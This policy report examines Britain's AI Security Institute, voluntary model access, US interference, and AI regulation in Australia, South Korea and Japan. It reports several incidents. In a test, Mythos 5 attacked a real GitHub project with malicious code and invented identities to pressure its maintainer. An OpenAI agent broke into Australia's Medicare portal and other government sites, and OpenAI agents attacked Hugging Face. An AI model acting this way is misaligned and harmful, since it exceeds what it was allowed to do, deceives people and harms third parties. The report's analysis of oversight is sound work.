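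This letter was advice, and a business that ignored it broke no new law. NCSC's response to AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra was also advice. It told organisations that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and that they should disconnect systems that didn't need the internet. Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the centre, said the advice wasn't new, but AISI's finding had made it more urgent.

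AISI's work came closest to producing a binding rule in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised to consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules. It also promised to examine how to protect essential services from autonomous systems that escape human control. Ministers had introduced the bill in November 2025, before the Mythos findings, so they could affect only later additions to the bill.

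The government had promised only to consider such a duty, and it might not apply to AI developers. The stated purpose was to protect services such as hospitals and utilities, and the Cabinet Office said it would work out the details with the operators who would have to carry out the measures. A reporting duty on hospitals would still help, because officials would learn about failures without depending on a developer's goodwill.

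In finance, ministers had asked regulators mainly for help with growth. In January, Kendall and Kyle told regulators that growth was a top priority and that regulation should actively support investment and innovation (*How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, 2026). The Bank of England and its banking supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, replied by letter on 1 April (Breeden and Woods, *The Bank and the PRA’s response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*, 2026). This exchange came before the Mythos findings. By late November the Bank was warning of risks from frontier models, but there is no public sign that AISI's tests had led to a new duty for banks or their AI suppliers.

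Parliament had more trouble than ministers in reaching AISI. In July 2026 MPs on the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet its staff for their inquiry into AI, business and work. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had waited almost two months for a response, and that the proposed date fell in a recess when its members were unavailable. It called the meeting central to its evidence-gathering. Two months later it published its list of gaps in British AI law. AISI may have been busy, but if partnership is to produce better laws, the people who examine and vote on them need to hear what officials have learned from it.

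After the Hugging Face break-in, a UK parliamentary committee asked the government in a published letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether it was considering new statutory requirements. AISI's research can help answer part of this by showing whether companies' safeguards work, but ministers still have to decide how much risk to accept and whom to make responsible for it. The government said AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was "not intended to make policy recommendations".

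### Standards and laws abroad

AISI has had more influence on how other governments test AI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Several of these bodies, and independent testers in the United States and elsewhere, use Inspect, AISI's free software for evaluating models. In 2026 AISI agreed to work more closely with the Australian AI Safety Institute, issued a joint statement with Germany and released more of its testing software.

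Shared testing methods could later help governments adopt common rules. A law that requires companies to test their models works better if officials agree on how to run the tests, and a company then can't so easily choose the most lenient examiner. Soon after its November letter, AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research and managing risks. A future law could make such standards compulsory. Until then, developers decide how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits.

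AISI's approach may have influenced US policy, but that policy has remained voluntary. In May, The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering rules to vet AI models in a way that resembled AISI's work. By July, the government was negotiating voluntary standards with AI companies for releasing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*).

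The European Union legislated without a partnership of the British kind. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Britain has had experience of testing models since 2023 but has still not written any such rules. Defenders of partnership can argue, perhaps rightly, that the EU would have written better rules if it had had more of this experience.

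Lack of knowledge therefore does not explain well why Britain has no law binding AI developers. By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models and could describe their dangers in detail. A law could require developers to submit future models for testing or report accidents without officials knowing exactly how those models would behave. AISI's experience would matter far more for a detailed technical rule, such as a limit on what a model may do without supervision, and its access may still improve regulation if ministers write one. So far that access has made products safer and ministers better informed, but it has not led to binding duties on developers.

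### Who benefits when AISI finds a fault?

Critics can object that AISI improves the companies' products at public expense. Many of its researchers gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for salaries of up to £145,000, so the companies get help from people they might otherwise have had to hire at much higher salaries.

The public benefits too, probably more than the companies do. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the patients suffer most of the harm and the developer suffers little of it. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend less on safeguards than the public would want. AISI makes up some of this shortfall. Telling the company about a fault first also makes sense, because publishing it immediately would help people who want to exploit it.

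Rishi Sunak, by then an adviser to Anthropic, defended AISI to The New York Times by saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". But AISI's researchers also help companies improve their safeguards, and when they then evaluate those safeguards, they are partly judging their own advice. Financial auditors face a similar conflict, and since 2002 American law has restricted the consulting work they may do for companies whose accounts they check. AISI could reduce this problem by having different people advise a company and evaluate its finished product, though few people have the necessary skills.

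Personal financial interests are easier to deal with. Ian Hogarth, AISI's co-founder and chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after he joined. The company's value later rose from about $4 billion to possibly $900 billion, so he gave up a great deal of money to avoid the conflict.

AISI's conduct is harder to judge when a fix would cost a company far more than some engineers' time. In their joint work in 2025, AISI and the companies wanted the same thing, since a developer gains little from a filter that lets through instructions for a biological weapon. They would disagree if AISI thought a company should delay a profitable model for six months or remove its most popular feature. No company is publicly known to have done either at AISI's request.

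AISI might also gain a stake in the industry's growth. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to support Britain's AI assurance firms, which check AI systems for paying customers. The government thinks this market could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI would maintain Inspect as a common tool for these firms and help set requirements for those that test AI in critical infrastructure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would go beyond AISI's current remit and need a political decision. More independent testers would make the government less reliant on developers' own claims. But AISI would be promoting firms whose customers include the developers it tests, which would bring it closer to a dual mandate.

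## Can a government test AI models independently when access is voluntary?

AISI relies on voluntary access, so it had no legal means to demand access in September 2026, when it went without Anthropic's newest model and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back other models. AISI regained access within weeks.

### How AISI gets a model

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in a letter that the institute has "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Under these voluntary arrangements, the company decides which model to provide and when. AISI can ask for a different model or more time but can't insist on either.

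The three memoranda are public, but the detailed testing agreements are not. Outsiders therefore don't know:

- how long before a release the company must provide a model, and how long AISI may keep testing it;
- which versions AISI receives, and how heavily it may use them;
- what its staff may tell other people, including MPs;
- whether a company may read a draft report, ask for changes or delay publication.

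AISI tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards disabled for its December report, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is much deeper access than a customer gets, though as of May AISI still received no information about how companies train their models.

The length of access matters more as tests get longer. In the same report, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into a simulated company network. Ten such runs in sequence would take almost 18 days. AISI could run all ten at once and finish in about two days, but only if OpenAI let it use enough computing power. A company that wanted AISI to find less could therefore agree to a test but allow too little time for it.

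AISI's staff have signed strict non-disclosure agreements, according to the September column in Mint. The columnist wrote that they privately voice worries about new AI systems and that many want more government intervention. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because no company would lend an unreleased model to people who might describe it to a competitor. But the text of the agreements is not public, so it is unclear whether a researcher could tell Parliament that a company had allowed three days for a test that needed three weeks.

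Ministers can also influence what AISI publishes, because it is part of the Cabinet Office. Burnham saw the December findings on OpenAI's models before the public did, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. He also asked AISI to publish its November warning letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. He could presumably have kept the letter private. No law requires AISI to publish a report on every model it tests.

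AISI published its findings on Mythos and GPT-6.2 Astra only after the companies had announced or released the models. If it influenced their release decisions, it therefore did so through private advice, which outsiders cannot assess.

In April 2024 Politico reported that some developers that had agreed to testing at Britain's AI Safety Summit had not let the country's AI Safety Institute (AISI) test their models before release. Access then improved without a law, and that November AISI and its American counterpart published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In August 2025 about 60 British MPs and peers accused Google DeepMind of breaking a voluntary international safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without first publishing details of its safety tests. The company denied breaking the pledge.

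### Washington takes more control

In those earlier disputes, the companies decided how much to share. In 2026 the American government took a larger part in deciding who could use their best models. In May it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had updated its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

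In June the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after officials found a way round their safeguards. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including employees of American AI companies, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide for several weeks. AISI had received Mythos and Fable before their release, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The US government lifted the controls at the end of the month, but at first only American organisations with approval regained access to Mythos 5.

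Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, said this was the first time the government had made such a request before a launch. In August, CNBC reported that the government was also deciding which organisations could join the programmes through which Anthropic and OpenAI share their most restricted models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the White House described participation as "voluntary", but CNBC's two unnamed sources disputed that.

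The Financial Times reported in August that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest AI models, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika's summary of the newspaper's reporting.

### The missing model

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but AISI did not get access to it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said the model was available only to some American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. It gave no further explanation. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that same week.

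On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in Parliament about the missing model, Mythos 5.1. In the reply quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help to reduce them, but he did not mention the model. De Zoete was more direct, writing to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model".

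On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which was also one of the two offices behind the June request to OpenAI. A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure the models were secure before companies shared them with partners, and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

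The news was awkward for Burnham, who had met Trump at the United Nations two days earlier and had spent the week promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety. The British government told Bloomberg that AISI was still working closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic (Business Standard).

The official described this as a delay rather than a ban. But if the American review lasted until release day, AISI would have no time to test the model beforehand.

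On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed the newspaper's account that Narayan had lobbied privately for the change. The next day Narayan said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked about access, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express).

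The evidence for each part of this story varies in strength.

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before release | Confirmed by de Zoete |
| Washington asked Anthropic to withhold that model | Unnamed British officials suspected it, without confirmation |
| The White House asked both companies to hold back new models | An unnamed American official defended the policy, and an unnamed British official confirmed the report |
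| The White House withdrew the request | A Telegraph report, which fits Narayan's later statement |
| Narayan's lobbying caused the reversal | The Telegraph's account, and his own reference to "conversations we've had" |
| AISI then tested Gemini 4 Argon | Confirmed by Narayan |

The Gemini test is weak evidence of a reversal. Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google may have been free to share its model all along. AISI's December report is better evidence, because OpenAI confirmed that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Narayan did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

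Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1 the gap was at least 40 days, and AISI could no longer test that model before its launch. It is also unclear how strictly the White House applied its policy. If the policy covered every new frontier model, either American agencies finished with GPT-6 Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release, or Washington made an exception.

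### Britain depends on two decisions

AISI can test a model only if the company offers it and Washington does not object. In June Washington used its legal powers to block foreign customers' access to Anthropic's best models. In September it reportedly only made a request, which Anthropic and OpenAI could have refused. But after the June block, a company like Anthropic might comply with a request it disliked, or hold a model back before anyone asked. It could also act for commercial reasons, and the public evidence does not show which explanation applies to Mythos 5.1.

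British ministers therefore can't secure access just by staying on good terms with the companies. If they propose a frontier AI law, they have to consider how both Washington and the developers will react. Trump had dismissed Burnham's idea of common global rules as a "globalist scheme". No public evidence shows that he made AISI's access conditional on British policy, but a cautious official might worry that he would.

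If the Telegraph is right, Britain also has some influence. The United States may benefit from AISI's work, because its own testing agency has a much smaller budget. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told the Mint columnist that AISI would be a good candidate to evaluate companies' models. Britain's influence remains a guess, because neither the White House nor the companies had explained the reversal when The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported it.

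OpenAI and Anthropic say they would act on AISI's warnings. On 13 October Byrne's committee questioned them, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company could stop training a model or decide not to release it if AISI or the intelligence services reported a danger. Anthropic's representative, Lord Booth-Smith, said it would withdraw a model if they produced convincing evidence that the model was dangerous. Both warned that they might not be able to switch off a model running on another company's computers, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

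These promises are useful, but AISI can't produce convincing evidence about a model it has never tested, and the company decides whether the evidence is convincing. The same committee found that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

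### Has the dependence changed what AISI publishes?

Less than two weeks after Narayan announced that AISI was testing the newest models, AISI published serious criticism of how Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved in a July cyber test. The model attacked a real project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it submitted malicious code and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found that the model carried on even after being told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. If AISI had feared losing access again, it would have had good reason to delay or soften this report.

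But Anthropic took part in the review and published its own analysis the same day, including perhaps the most damaging figure. When Anthropic replayed the test from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The episode is good evidence that AISI will publish a serious fault when the company is also willing to disclose it. A fault that the company wanted to hide would be a harder test of AISI's independence. If AISI agreed to keep such a fault secret, outsiders would probably never know.

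AISI had already published a blog post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 when the press reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unlikely to have withheld the new model as punishment for criticism, because it kept the model from every organisation outside the United States and cooperated on the October review.

In December AISI attached many caveats to its finding that OpenAI's models had broken into the simulated network. No human defenders were watching the network, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features. A configuration mistake also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The caveats helped OpenAI by making its models seem less dangerous. But several of them exposed weaknesses in AISI's own test, and a careful researcher would have included them no matter who had made the models.

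AISI and ministers were more guarded about access itself. After the Politico report, AISI's spokesperson gave ITPro a statement that opened almost identically to the government's statement to Bloomberg, calling Britain "a world leader in AI security". Neither statement said whether the White House had made the request. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

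Ministers may have judged that complaining publicly would annoy both Washington and the companies, and private lobbying seems to have worked. But MPs and the public learned about the American request from Politico instead of from their own government. The government's silence is the clearest sign that dependence affected what officials said, though they were protecting relations with an ally as well as with the companies.

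The effect on AISI's recommendations is harder to judge. In November 2024 its leaders publicly supported giving it a legal footing. The following July an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, answered that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, which makes the regulators of fields such as health or finance mainly responsible. AISI's directors work for the government and would not normally campaign against its policy, so if they said less about legal powers afterwards, that would not show that a company had influenced them.

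### Could a British law reach an American company?

AISI's lack of legal power would matter less if no British law could secure access to the models. OpenAI and Anthropic develop their main models largely in the United States, where British officials have no authority. If British law required a company to share a model with AISI and American export law forbade sharing it with foreigners, the company would have to break one of the two laws. It would probably obey the American one, because the US government can do the company more damage.

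Supporters of a law can reply that Parliament could still control what companies sell in Britain. It could treat a new frontier model like an imported medicine and forbid its sale until AISI had tested it. A company that refused testing would lose its British sales of that model, and could also be fined if it had staff or property in Britain.

How well a testing requirement worked would depend on the model. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If the companies wanted to sell these models in Britain, the requirement would have given them a commercial reason to let AISI see them first. They could also have told the White House that British law left them no choice, which might have been enough to resist a request but not an export ban.

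The same law would probably not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was offering that model only to American organisations, so it had no British sales to lose. A rule about sales also would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Models with restricted access are often the ones AISI most needs to see, because companies tend to restrict models they think are especially dangerous. For the most restricted models, Britain would still have to negotiate with Washington.

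Carrying out the threat to block sales would also harm Britain. British businesses would have to do without the model while their foreign competitors used it. The government has its own reason to avoid a block, since it plans to use frontier AI to defend its departments against cyberattacks. A company that knew this might expect ministers to give way, especially if Britain accounted for only a small share of its sales.

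A threat to restrict sales could be more credible if it covered a larger market. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, praised the speed of AISI's work on the first Mythos model but argued that Britain lacked the power to enforce anything. He wanted the European Union to combine expertise like AISI's with its own regulatory powers. Britain could also coordinate its requirements with the EU's, so that a company that refused a test would risk losing sales in both markets.

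A law would be easier to enforce against Google DeepMind than against the other companies because it has its headquarters in London. But if the law burdened it much more than its competitors, Google might move some of its work abroad. Ministers could reduce that risk by applying the same conditions to every company that sells a frontier model in Britain.

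## Have other governments with company partnerships regulated less?

Britain's record alone can't show whether partnerships weaken regulation, because ministers had other reasons to delay a law. Australia, South Korea, Japan and Canada have also made agreements with AI developers while deciding how to regulate them. If the agreements weaken regulation, plans for binding rules should shrink after the signing. In Australia, Japan and Canada, the plans had already shrunk or lapsed before the signing. South Korea passed its law before its agreement and kept the law afterward. Australia went back to binding rules seven months after signing with Anthropic, following a break-in by another company's AI agent.

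### Australia sets aside its guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. Organisations that built or used such systems would have had to test them, keep records, let people oversee them and tell the public when AI affected a decision. The proposals also covered the most capable general-purpose models in any setting, because nobody can foresee all their uses. Ministers offered three ways to put the guardrails into law: amend existing laws one field at a time, pass a framework law that would adapt many of them together, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy.

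A Senate committee backed the single Act that November. It wanted the law to list general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, as high-risk, according to ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft*. The senators also complained that the large technology companies that gave evidence had shown a "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions", according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*.

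Ed Husic, the minister behind the guardrails, lost his cabinet post after the May 2025 election. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had looked for gaps in existing law. In its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the government dropped the idea of a separate law and relied on existing ones, with help from a new AI Safety Institute.

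The Australian Government (2026) confirmed this in its formal reply to the senators on 1 April 2026, saying that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks. The institute would receive A$29.8 million over four years to test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators, but it "will not be a regulator". Tim Ayres, Husic's successor, signed a memorandum with Anthropic on the same day. The government had already dropped the guardrails four months earlier, though the timing of the signing looks bad.

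### Australia's agreements with the companies

OpenAI's best-known Australian agreement is with NextDC, an Australian data-centre operator. The two companies signed a memorandum in December 2025 to develop an A$7 billion AI campus in western Sydney, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI strikes deal for US$4.6bil AI centre in Australia* (2025). The federal government was not a party to it, but ministers welcomed it the same day. Ayres, Chalmers and Charlton, in *$7 billion infrastructure deal to boost AI in Australia*, linked the investment to the National AI Plan, which they had published that week.

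Critics' best Australian evidence comes from that week, when the government gave up a law that would have covered OpenAI's models and OpenAI announced a very large investment. But the Productivity Commission had recommended in August that the government pause the law, and no public document shows that OpenAI made its investment conditional on the government doing so.

The federal government later signed a memorandum with Anthropic, on 1 April 2026, and published a similar one with Microsoft on 23 April (Australian Government, 2026). In August, South Australia became the first Australian state to sign one with OpenAI, covering training, research and trials of AI in public services. The state also hoped to attract technology investment to Adelaide, according to techAU's *South Australia just inked a historic AI deal with OpenAI*.

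Australia has released some internal papers of the kind missing in Britain. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), a briefing published under freedom of information law, set out what ministers should seek from Anthropic's chief executive. The aims were, in order, to encourage the company's "investment and operations in Australia", to mark the signing of the memorandum, and to stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. Officials also suggested telling Amodei that Australia was "a great place for Anthropic to invest".

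The briefing is good evidence of motive and supports the idea that a government may court a company it might one day have to regulate, but it is not evidence that officials traded away a rule. The published parts don't mention the guardrails or a frontier AI law. Officials blacked out several passages, including everything under the heading "Sensitivities", which they withheld under an exemption for material that could damage international relations. They may have been worried about the US government as well as Anthropic.

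The emails released with the briefing show that officials and Anthropic discussed government policy while negotiating the memorandum. In March 2026 a senior official asked the company to discuss how the memorandum could recognise the government's "proposed Expectations", a set of voluntary conditions for data centres. His staff considered sending Anthropic a copy, and one official proposed thanking the company for its "previous engagement" on the subject. That wording suggests Anthropic had already discussed with officials some conditions that would apply to it. But the government also benefited, because Anthropic agreed in the final memorandum to follow the Expectations.

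Australia's memorandum with Anthropic protects regulation more explicitly than Britain's three. According to the Australian Government's text, it gives the company no preferential treatment in "regulatory decisions", procurement or grants. This should stop officials from citing the partnership as a reason to treat Anthropic leniently. It offers less protection when ministers privately fear losing an investment, because they can delay a law without giving any company preferential treatment.

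The Australian government also refused to give AI developers an exemption from copyright law, which they wanted so that they could train models on Australian books, songs and news without permission. It ruled this out in October 2025, while it was discussing investment with Anthropic, and repeated the position on the day it signed the memorandum. If its dealings with AI companies had compromised its independence, it would probably have been more flexible.

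Some Australians thought the agreement with Anthropic achieved too little. AAP's *AI giant Anthropic signs safety pact with Australia* quotes a critic who said that making one company's models safe "won't be good enough" if those from Google, OpenAI and others are not. Within three months, an OpenAI agent had gone somewhere it was not supposed to go. The critic also wanted real public funding rather than reliance on a document with no legal force.

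### An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal

Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, had an online portal where anyone could look up statistics on medical services. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into the portal.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to access private data held by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved public and non-public files.

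OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records" or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the direct consequences as minor. But the agent had also reached other government sites, and OpenAI named four agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

The Australian government learned of the break-in very late:

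| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute know of it | 92 |

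OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took almost two months to find the incident, which its staff discovered while reviewing billions of training and test runs, and another four weeks to report it. The second delay is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew that its agent had broken into a foreign government's computer. Services Australia was slow too. OpenAI had written to a public address for reporting security flaws, which staff checked only once a day. The news then took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office.

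OpenAI knew how to reach Australian officials quickly. In August 2025 an employee emailed the industry department in confidence, four days before the company planned to announce its Australian office, according to emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). The official thanked her for the "early heads up". This friendly contact did not lead OpenAI to share bad news promptly, though there may be an innocent explanation. Security researchers normally report a flaw to the address set up for the purpose, and OpenAI's security staff may not have spoken to the colleagues who dealt with ministers.

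OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitting that its models had accessed the sites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. It also set up a local taskforce on AI and cyber risk. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

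### The promise of a regulator

Albanese ordered a rapid review by several government agencies, led by his own department. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but kept the full report secret. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

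The review recommended that the government consider making companies report safety incidents by fixed deadlines. This would cover cyber incidents caused by AI agents, and models behaving in ways their developers did not intend. It also suggested legal protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and weaknesses. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported that the government was to consider changing the criminal law to punish "egregious regulatory non-compliance". Another possible offence would apply to companies that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models caused.

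That offence would close a gap in the law. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, said it was unclear whether the break-in had violated any Australian law. Hacking laws generally punish people who mean to enter a computer without permission, but OpenAI had asked only for research on medical spending, and the agent broke in on its own.

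On the same day Albanese and three other ministers announced that they would legislate for mandatory protections. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
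- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- report incidents to the government rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", while the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise and assess models. The institute is part of the industry department, which signed the memoranda with Anthropic and Microsoft, so the government plans to separate enforcement from testing and promotion.

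These are still only promises, as ministers have published no draft law and given no starting date. They described frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge" of current technology, which is too vague for a company to know whether the law would cover it. They also haven't said how large the penalties would be, what would count as an incident or how fast a company would have to report one. OpenAI's four-week delay would clearly have breached a duty to report within 24 hours, but if the duty were only to report "rapidly", its lawyers might have been able to dispute the breach.

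A parliamentary committee on AI has since added some detail in a final report with 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. The committee wants evaluators to work inside the companies with "employee-like access" to their systems. Companies that train models abroad might meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, which could give Britain's AISI a part in enforcing an Australian law. The committee also wants to stop regulators from penalising a company based on information it had to report. Regulators could still investigate the incident themselves and impose penalties based on other evidence.

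### Did the incident change Australian policy?

Albanese's government firmly opposed a separate AI law in April 2026 and promised one in November. The Medicare incident probably explains part of the change, but the government was already moving towards regulation. Parliament set up the AI committee on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*), three weeks before OpenAI's email. By then it was already public that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In October, UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, citing Australia's ABC News, reported that the government had earlier aimed to introduce legislation on standards for data centres and frontier models by the end of the year.

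The incident therefore seems more likely to have shaped the law's contents than to have started work on it. All six duties reflect advice that the committee sent to Albanese on 12 October, after the incident had become public. Incident reporting and the possible new offence both address what went wrong in June. A break-in at a health agency is also much easier to explain to voters than an attack on a website for AI developers, and the break-in gave ministers a reason to legislate that didn't depend on predictions about future models.

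Australia is a weaker test of partnerships than it first appears, because the federal government's partners were Anthropic and Microsoft, while the company that embarrassed it was OpenAI. Ministers have not yet had to punish a partner, though the proposed duties would also cover Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) mentions OpenAI's involvement in building the Sydney data centre, alongside growing local opposition to such projects. Ministers wanted that investment, but they still criticised OpenAI publicly and promised to regulate it.

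### South Korea keeps its law and postpones the fines

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, making the country one of the first with a general AI law in force. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI and label some of its output. They have extra duties when AI affects matters such as health care, hiring or loans. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for handling safety incidents. Large foreign providers must appoint a local representative whom officials can hold responsible.

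The Ministry of Science and ICT, which is responsible for the Act, signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 1 October 2025. On the same day, Samsung and SK, two of the country's largest business groups, agreed to supply OpenAI's data-centre programme. The government had a strong economic reason to please OpenAI less than four months before the Act took effect, but it didn't repeal or delay the Act.

South Korea's government did, however, suspend fines for at least a year, and it will investigate only exceptional cases during that time, such as those involving deaths. The government was already planning this grace period in September 2025, before it signed the memorandum. South Korean start-ups had asked for more time to prepare, and the grace period applies to them as well. These facts count against seeing it as a reward for OpenAI, as critics could.

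The grace period makes little financial difference to a company like OpenAI, because the maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, about US$20,000. The Act's effect on frontier developers will depend more on whether officials order them to change a product, and whether the companies obey.

In July 2023, South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, fined OpenAI 3.6 million won for reporting a data leak too late. The leak had exposed details of 687 South Korean ChatGPT users. The fine was tiny, but the regulator had an enforceable reporting deadline, which Australia lacked when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal.

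### Japan chooses a law without penalties

Japan considered binding duties on frontier developers before it had partnerships with them. In February 2024 a group in the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed a law that would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report to the government, with penalties for noncompliance.

Japan's parliament passed a much gentler law in May 2025. The Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies set up a national AI headquarters under the prime minister and required a national AI plan. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and give guidance, but the Act has no fines. Other laws, such as privacy, copyright and criminal law, still apply to AI, and some carry penalties.

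OpenAI and Japan's Digital Agency announced in October 2025 that they would work together on AI for civil servants. Later that month Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the Japan AI Safety Institute on evaluating models. These agreements can't have caused the choice parliament made in May, but both companies had been talking to Japanese officials since before then. OpenAI opened its Tokyo office in April 2024, just after the party group made its proposal.

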